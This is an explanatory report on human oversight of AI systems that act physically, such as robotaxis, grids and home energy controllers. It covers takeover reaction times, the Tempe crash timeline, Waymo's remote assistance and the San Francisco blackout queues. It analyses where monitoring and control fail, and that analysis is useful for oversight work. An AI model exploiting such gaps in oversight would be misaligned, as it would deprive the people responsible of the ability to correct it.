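# Oversight of AI systems that act continuously in vehicles, homes and infrastructure

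## What are pervasive AI systems, and what counts as overseeing them?

Pervasive AI systems are programs that run in many connected devices or installations and sense and act continuously. They drive taxis, set the heating in houses and help to balance power grids. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text that a person can use or ignore, a pervasive system applies a brake or opens a valve, usually before anyone has seen the decision. Oversight is the work people do to keep the risks of such a system low, from setting its limits in advance to investigating failures. Because nobody can examine every action as it happens, much of this work has to be something other than approving actions.

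Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no one at the wheel, are the easiest case to count. Alphabet's Waymo, the American market leader, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

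### The control loop

Engineers use the term "cyber-physical system" for a system in which software senses and changes the physical world. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a public group convened by NIST, the US standards agency, defines such systems as combining computation, communication, sensing and actuation with physical systems to carry out time-sensitive functions. Actuation means turning a command into a physical effect through an actuator, such as a brake, valve, lock or switch.

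The sensors, software and actuators in a pervasive AI system form a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software interprets the measurements and selects an action, an actuator carries it out, and the sensors then measure the changed surroundings. Because each round affects the next, a small mistake may correct itself a moment later, or it may grow.

In a driverless car, cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the position and speed of everything nearby. Software estimates what each object is and where it is heading, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. If a cyclist drifts towards the lane, the car slows, and when the next measurements show a wider gap, the software eases the brake. All this takes a fraction of a second. Systems like this can also contain smaller ones and form part of larger ones. NIST describes the steering, brakes and powertrain as cyber-physical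 systems in their own right under a central computing unit. Outside the car, a junction's signals sense and direct the traffic, and a regional centre adjusts the signals.

An error early in the cycle affects every later step that depends on it. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, so the planning software began to pull the car over, which is ordinarily the cautious thing to do, when it should have stayed still.

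A home energy system runs the same kind of loop far more slowly. Thermometers and meters report the indoor temperature, solar output and battery charge. Software compares these with a weather forecast and the current electricity price, then starts the heat pump, charges the battery or waits. The house warms over about half an hour, and the thermometers register the change. A wrong decision usually wastes money or makes the house uncomfortable, and somebody at home has time to notice, though mistakes are more dangerous for a frail resident in a cold week.

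On a power grid, the control loop may have to run in well under a second. Alternating current runs at 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country, and this frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. A controller measures the drop and orders a battery to discharge or a large consumer to switch off. When the next measurement confirms that the frequency has recovered, the controller maintains or withdraws the order. If the response comes too late, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage.

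NIST lists several roles a person can have in such a loop: controlling the system or sharing control of it, using it, receiving its output, and being measured and acted upon by it. A pedestrian in front of a robotaxi has only the last of these roles. The people at risk often do not control the system, which is one reason oversight cannot be left to the user alone.

### Speed, scale and coupling

Fast systems leave people too little time to oversee each action. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers set the controller's limits beforehand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, and suggests reducing the speed or scope of their decisions until people can keep up. That is a realistic option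 for a heating controller, but it would defeat the purpose of a battery that steadies a power grid.

Scale, meaning the number of actions each person has to oversee, can defeat oversight even when every action is slow. A person could check one household's heating plan in a minute, but couldn't check the plans of 100,000 households every half hour. If a car revises its path ten times a second, it makes 36,000 revisions in an hour of driving, and 4,000 cars make 144 million, which is more than any staff could review. Operators therefore have to choose which events need a person's attention. Software makes many of these choices, as when a robotaxi requests remote assistance (advice from a distant person while the car keeps driving itself). A person may never see the events that the software fails to flag.

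Coupling means that one system's action changes the situation another system faces. A car that brakes makes the car behind it brake. NIST gives the example of a traffic jam, which arises from the interaction of many vehicles and cannot be found by examining each one separately. Some links are less visible. Niazi, Hassani and Lee (2026), in *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems*, point to the cloud services, identity checks and outside data feeds that many deployments share, where one fault can reach systems with little else in common. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, single out electricity and communications networks because local failures there often escalate. Watching each device more closely does not solve this, since the whole can go wrong while every device stays within its own limits.

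The heat pump shows how the three interact. A single pump acts slowly, its errors do little harm, and it is easy to switch off. But if a hundred thousand pumps start in the same minute because they all respond to the same low price, they put a sudden load on the grid, and the grid's controllers have less than a second to deal with it.

### Before, during and after

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system. Someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. The paper considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A passenger who happens to sit near a stop button would not meet this definition, because nobody has assigned or trained the passenger to watch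 the system.

Manheim and Homewood draw the boundary differently. They use "control" for technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" mainly for governance and for finding and remedying failures. Laws and much of the literature use "oversight" for both, and this wider sense is hard to avoid. The narrower sense is still useful as a warning, because Manheim and Homewood observe that oversight can prevent a failure only if a means of control is already in place.

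Before deployment, oversight consists of design limits, testing and approval. Designers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, which the industry calls its operational design domain. Testers look for failures, and a company or regulator decides whether to approve the car for use. These measures have the major advantage of not requiring anyone to react quickly, but they do depend on foresight. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and awaiting instructions. This assumes that someone will be there to notice. If the operator later uses the same cars for deliveries with nobody inside, the assumption fails even though the software hasn't changed.

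During operation, which engineers call runtime, people or monitoring software watch the system and intervene. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied this in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. These agents did not control physical equipment, and mistakes in a data file are less dangerous, but one of their observations also applies to physical systems. They found that a pause button does not help a person who cannot tell what the system has done or when to press it. To intervene in time, the overseer must understand the system, see what it is doing and have some real control over it. In a physical system, the overseer needs all three within the time the loop allows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise calls for reviewers to have live access to logs and test results, and acknowledges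 that this kind of oversight is only really possible with automation of its own, which makes the overseer dependent on a second machine to follow the first.

After a failure, investigators reconstruct the event, engineers change the software, and courts or insurers settle who pays. This can take months and still be useful, because it gives firms a reason to be careful, helps to stop the same failure recurring and warns other firms. But it can't undo a collision, whereas a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it catches the fraud in time. Yang and colleagues treat such irreversible effects as a main difference between AI that acts physically and conventional AI. Oversight of fast physical systems therefore relies more on work done before deployment than oversight of software whose mistakes an operator can undo.

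### Two meanings of keeping pace

Asking oversight to "keep pace" with AI conflates two tasks. The first is to react within a control loop, by detecting a dangerous command and stopping it before the actuator has carried it out. The time available may be milliseconds on a power grid and an hour in a house. The second is to revise rules, tests and approvals as the technology changes, which takes from days to years.

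Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. They acknowledge that people may be unable to oversee some systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that these systems may need guardrails put in place before deployment.

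Slow revision matters because an approved system does not stay the same. Niazi and colleagues describe the problem of drift. As the world changes, it no longer matches a model's training data, so the model performs worse and the evidence for its original approval becomes outdated unless somebody renews it. Updates can also change the system itself. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a change can affect several firms at once, and its effects may not be visible within any one firm until they have become a pattern of harm across the industry.

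An organisation can be quick to block commands that break its rules but fail to keep those rules up to date, or the reverse. A safety controller may take only milliseconds to block any command that breaks its rule, even though the rule was written before the car drove on motorways. A regulator may revise its rules every month and still have no way to stop a bad command in time. Updating an outdated rule requires people who hear about the change and have the authority to act on it, and faster machinery doesn't help with that.

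### Four modes of oversight

The terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command describe where people stand relative to the loop. All three appear in ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. In March 2026, Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, added full automation as a fourth category and matched each to tasks in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They based their conceptual scheme on earlier research, the EU's AI Act and technical standards, and ran no experiment to test whether people can do the jobs assigned to them.

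| Mode | What people do | A task that Sharma and Pursiainen assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set constraints and fallbacks beforehand, with no routine part in operation | Balancing load on a smart grid within milliseconds |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watch while the system acts by itself, and override it if necessary | Predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will need repair |
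| Human-in-the-loop | Approve an action before it happens | Restoring and reconfiguring a service |
| Human-in-command | Set goals, limits and escalation rules, within which the system acts | Managing a crisis, such as a large infrastructure failure |

For Sharma and Pursiainen, the crucial distinction is between a human on the loop and a human in the loop. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. A distracted supervisor is therefore dangerous in the maintenance case but only causes a delay in the restoration case, although delay also harms people when a hospital is waiting for power.

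Load balancing is left to the machine because people are physically too slow, on condition that designers have assured its safety. The AI Act requires human oversight of many such systems but does not prohibit fully automated operation. Service restoration needs human approval because a mistake could do major physical, social or environmental harm. People take command in crises partly because AI handles variation best when it resembles the training data, and a crisis may not resemble anything in that data. Sharma and Pursiainen admit that people also do badly in crises, when stress and too much information narrow their attention. Their case for human command therefore rests on accountability as well as performance, since someone has to answer for decisions such as which district loses power.

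They expect one installation to use several modes at once or switch between them, but this is the least developed part of the scheme. It assigns the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation and the handling of large-scale failures to human command, though a cascade that the automation does not stop can become a large-scale failure. The paper lists considerations for choosing a mode, such as risk, response time and the operator's mental workload, but gives no threshold for switching from one mode to another. The same problem arises in transport, where the scheme recommends on-the-loop supervision for routine driving and human approval or command in emergencies, when there may be no time to consult anyone.

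Full automation and human command are also more alike than the table suggests. In both, the system acts within limits that people set earlier, and no one approves each action. They differ in whether someone remains responsible for those limits, revises them when conditions change, and can be reached when the system encounters a situation the limits do not cover.

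## When is a person fast enough to intervene?

A person can prevent harm only if five steps fit into the time available. Somebody or something has to detect the hazard, the information has to reach the person, and the person has to understand it, decide what to do and act. The last step includes the time the machine takes to respond, because a car keeps moving after its driver has pressed the brake. As a condition:

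detection + communication + understanding + decision + physical response < time before harm

Timing starts when the hazard first becomes detectable, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The steps can overlap, since a driver may move a foot towards the brake before working out what is ahead, so adding up their times slightly overestimates the total. Communication takes longer over greater distances, and a remote helper who is busy with another vehicle adds waiting time. Response times also vary, so the condition has to hold for slow responses as well as average ones.

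The table below applies the condition to four situations. The car's time limit comes from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The drivers' response times come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled experiments on how quickly people take control from automation. The industrial example uses a rule of thumb from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The building's temperatures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

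| Situation | Time left for a response | Time a person needs | Is a person fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid fault upsets the balance of supply and demand | Milliseconds, the time Sharma and Pursiainen give for balancing load | 0.87 seconds on average just to brake at an obvious red stop sign, in an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite | No |
| A pedestrian crosses in front of a car at about 45 mph | 2 to 4 seconds to notice and start responding (NTSB) | 2.25 seconds on average in urgent takeovers (Zhang and colleagues) | Sometimes |
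| An industrial process drifts out of range | From a few seconds to several minutes (Bainbridge) | Several minutes to work out what is happening (Bainbridge) | Only if the process can safely wait that long |
| A building overheats | 3 hours, if the temperature rises from 26°C to a dangerous 32°C at 2°C an hour | Minutes, once someone has noticed | Yes, if someone notices |

Even with training, a person could not react fast enough to intervene in the grid. In the building, reaction speed hardly matters, but three hours can easily pass before anyone notices the problem if the residents are asleep or out. The car is the difficult case because a second or two decides the outcome. It is also the case researchers have measured most.

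### How quickly drivers take over

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself while the participant sits in it, often reading or watching a film. Then the automation issues a takeover request, or a hazard appears, and the simulator records how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

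The slowest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, so takeover time partly reflects how urgent they think the situation is. In urgent situations, mostly with eight seconds or less before a collision, the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers who had to keep watching the road averaged 2.14 seconds, and those whose automation allowed them to do something else averaged 2.80 seconds.

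The standard deviation here describes how much the averages differ between experimental conditions. Individual drivers differ more than that. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. If individual times follow a log-normal curve with that ratio, a common shape for reaction times, an average of 2.72 seconds implies that roughly one driver in twenty needs more than 5 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe.

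Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reached a similar view in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a more recent review of 100 articles. They concluded that no fixed amount of time can suit every driver and situation, and saw little value in calculating a new average.

Simulators may also make drivers look faster than they are. Participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen, while a commuter who has had months of uneventful driving has much less reason to expect a failure. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time they take over. The averages also leave out participants who never responded.

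But participants may hurry less in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. From 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies. Some of that gap may exist because a manufacturer's test driver has the job of watching for failures. The evidence on whether simulators understate the delay is therefore mixed, and their results are more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for estimating exact times.

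Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first action, when the danger may still be growing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

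People often take over when they see a danger growing, so this does not mean that the drivers made things worse. Many were clearly alert. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. But the car needed time to slow down. Wang and Zhou estimate that half the conflicts in the closing cases took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five.

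### Why people stop watching

A takeover request at least alerts the driver to a problem. Without one, the person has to notice the problem unaided, and people do this badly when problems are rare. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Detecting rare problems therefore requires an automatic alarm, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails.

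Reliability makes the problem worse because people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, as the NTSB noted when reviewing research from aviation, shipping and industrial control. Monitoring a system too little because it has worked well so far is usually called "automation complacency".

A related problem is automation bias, in which a person looks at the machine's output but accepts it without enough checking. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, write that people who review the work of fluent generative models get tired and start to approve it superficially. Their account briefly summarizes other people's research and does not concern vehicles. Still, a control-room operator who confirms one sensible recommendation after another could easily fall into the same habit, and making sure the operator watches the screen would not be enough to prevent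 it.

Bainbridge argued more broadly that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. Operators also lose the daily practice that would prepare them for those emergencies. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and may make the process oscillate. This loss of practice is now a concern in utilities too.

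Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. Taking over also requires more skill than usual from someone whose skills have declined, so understanding the problem and deciding what to do take longest when time is short.

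Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it made them. If engineers installed the computer because it weighs more information faster than a person can, its operator cannot repeat its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, mainly of process plants, and its half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. But Bainbridge anticipated much of what went wrong in Tempe 35 years later.

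### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data and its inward-facing camera to reconstruct the final seconds.

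| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, but the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
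| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object", predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking | Looking down, and looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
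| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel | Began to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected the pedestrian early enough but did not determine where she was going. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

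Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. When the alert sounded, she had 0.2 seconds left, while the fastest average in the takeover studies is 0.69 seconds. Even then, the software would not brake hard, because Uber had limited emergency braking to cases where braking could avoid the collision entirely.

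The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It estimated that time at 2 to 4 seconds, but the actual operator looked up about one second before the crash. The low end of the estimate is shorter than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers, though someone already watching the road should react faster than a distracted participant in a simulator.

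She had spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Complacency is a better explanation than the half-hour limit on attention, which does not fit because the show was streaming before the car reached a public road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

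Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors. But they also wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures, which makes it hard to see the crash as one employee's lapse. Uber had banned phones, trained its operators for at least three weeks and told them to keep their hands and feet close to the controls. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings that would have shown whether operators followed these rules, and about five months before the crash the company had cut the crew from two people to one.

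Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, and nothing in the car checked that she was watching.

### Ways to gain time

Better alerts, attention monitoring, training and earlier warnings each act on a different part of the time condition. Their measured effects overlap, so adding them together would overstate their combined benefit.

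Better alerts shorten detection and communication. In the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although each comparison drew on five or fewer studies. The effect was smaller in a statistical model of all 129 studies, where removing the sound from a typical urgent request raised the average response time from 2.15 to 2.66 seconds. Indicating the hazard's location made no clear difference to speed, though it might help drivers choose the right response.

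All of this depends on the car recognising the hazard. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 dangerous cases in which a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, but a car that has not registered an obstacle cannot warn anyone about it. Making the system more sensitive would catch more hazards but also cause more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to suppress braking.

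Attention monitoring is also meant to help operators detect hazards sooner. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. In Tempe, an alert three seconds after the operator looked away would have sounded about three seconds before impact. The NTSB approved of the change but did not measure its effect.

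In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over from the automated system, while those doing a visual task with their hands free took only 0.29 seconds longer. Keeping phones out of drivers' hands could save more than a second in some cases. A camera can enforce a ban on holding phones, but it cannot establish whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention.

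Practice helps people understand, decide and respond physically. Participants were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. These gains appeared within a single experiment, whereas a real failure may come months after a driver's last practice. For plant operators, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, regular simulator sessions. The training should teach general strategies, since operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults. Bainbridge added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

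Earlier warnings give a person more time to respond. Drivers given more time use some of it, taking 1.35 seconds longer on average, but they also tend to take over more safely. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adding a buffer. They caution that drivers may ignore a very early request because it can seem like a false alarm, and that their approach needs further research.

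Sensor range limits how early a car can warn its driver. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. At 45 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in 7 seconds and 200 metres in 10. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 metres, so at that speed it could not have given 10 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car reaches that point in about a second and a half.

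Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds and give no warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, they should not build the process.

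## Can a small team supervise a large fleet?

Robotaxi companies rely on the car's software to handle dangers that develop within a few seconds, and on remote staff to help with slower problems. When the software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a request for advice to an employee in an operations centre, who may be thousands of miles away. Because each exchange is short, a few dozen people can serve thousands of cars, as long as the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars needed help at the same time.

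### How a car gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to the remote assistance team. It goes on making its own driving decisions in the meantime.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds the certification for that type of request.
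3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
4. The agent answers. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors now show, and follows, postpones or rejects it. The agent is then free to help another car.

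In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that answering a car's question takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car has usually resolved it on its own by then. The company pointed to a video in which a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes over a video link, so any delay in the connection delays the car's response. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that would let specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla, however, said in its letter to Markey that its operators may take direct control as a last resort and drive the car at up to 10 mph.

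The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. An agent who draws a path around a blocked lorry has largely decided where the car will go, even if the software decides when it is safe to move. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not operate the whole car from a distance. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) sees nothing shameful in the practice and wants people to talk about it as a normal partnership between humans and automated vehicles.

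Oversight depends more on what the car does when no answer comes. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars, so they are not on the loop in the usual sense. Zoox, another robotaxi company, likewise told Markey that its staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. The advice is optional if the car can carry on without a reply, but a car that will not move until somebody replies is a human-in-the-loop system while it waits.

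### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* on 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles will be parked or charging. The newsletter *Understanding AI*, quoted by Human Progress, called the number of agents surprisingly small, with big implications for Waymo's commercial viability.

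The connection is quick. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds. That would matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely, but much less to someone answering a question about traffic cones, because looking at the scene and replying takes seconds anyway. Waymo's figures exclude the time a request waits for a free agent.

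Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee that oversees transport, sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published their replies on 31 March with a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven refused to say how often their staff help the cars. Only Waymo used agents overseas. These agents, based in the Philippines, made up about half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Average delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds one way to at least 300, and no federal standard sets a limit. Every company also said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office doubted this after an incident in Austin, Texas.

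The dispute over overseas staff is partly about delay. Waymo argued that network routing affects delay more than distance does, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a delay two-thirds longer from abroad. Both are right, but the extra 100 milliseconds is a small part of an exchange that lasts several seconds. Markey's office has a stronger point about overseas agents' knowledge of American road rules, although Waymo says it trains them in these rules and that only a team in the United States handles collisions and contact with police.

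Waymo's refusal to disclose how often people help its cars is a bigger obstacle to judging whether 70 agents are enough. The agents' workload is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes, and Waymo has published neither figure. It called the number of requests a trade secret and argued that the count is a poor measure of driving quality because the cars resolve most questions before anyone replies. That is a fair objection to scoring the software by the count, but a city still needs the count to know how close the agents are to their limit on an ordinary evening.

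### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car also requests confirmation from a human agent and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo explained days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

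The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) gave its account in January. San Francisco's transport agency wrote the second filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
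| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
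| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car could stop several times.

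Waymo cautioned that the total included stops in ordinary congestion and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But it gave no durations, so the 96% could include a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before driving away. Waymo also stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. Some of those crossings presumably followed a confirmation, so the number does not show how well the cars would have done without one.

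The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The city considers these numbers too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It acknowledges, however, that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, mostly for reasons unrelated to Waymo.

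A second queue formed on the hotline Waymo runs for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

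The volume of requests may not fully explain the slow replies. Waymo's January filing attributed them to volume, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout* said at the time that problems with local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Both may have contributed, and they call for different remedies, because adding agents does not help when cars cannot connect to them.

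### How the queue grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly a team can fall behind. The numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its own. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, one agent can answer 120 an hour, and 70 agents can answer 8,400. If demand is normally 5,900 requests an hour, the agents are busy 70% of the time.

Now a blackout raises demand to 14,200 requests an hour. Every hour, 5,800 more requests arrive than the team can answer:

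backlog after half an hour = (14,200 − 8,400) × 0.5 = 2,900 requests

wait for a new request = 2,900 ÷ 8,400 = 0.35 hours, or about 21 minutes

The agents are working as fast as before, but an answer that used to take seconds now takes over 20 minutes. Even if demand returned to 5,900 requests an hour at that moment, the team would need about 70 minutes to clear the backlog, because it would have spare capacity for only 2,500 requests an hour.

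The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because it assumes that new requests keep coming however long the queue gets. If a waiting car sends only one question at a time, 829 cars can have at most 829 questions pending, not 2,900. If all of them had asked at once, 70 agents working only for them would have answered the last one in about six minutes. Longer waits would require another cause, such as questions that took several minutes to answer, too few agents with the right certification, or cars that asked again at the next dark junction.

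Managing the queue badly can also lengthen it. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have caused spiralling delays. Images from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent first answers a car that is stuck behind another, that car still cannot move until somebody helps the one in front. A system that handles each car's request separately cannot take this into account.

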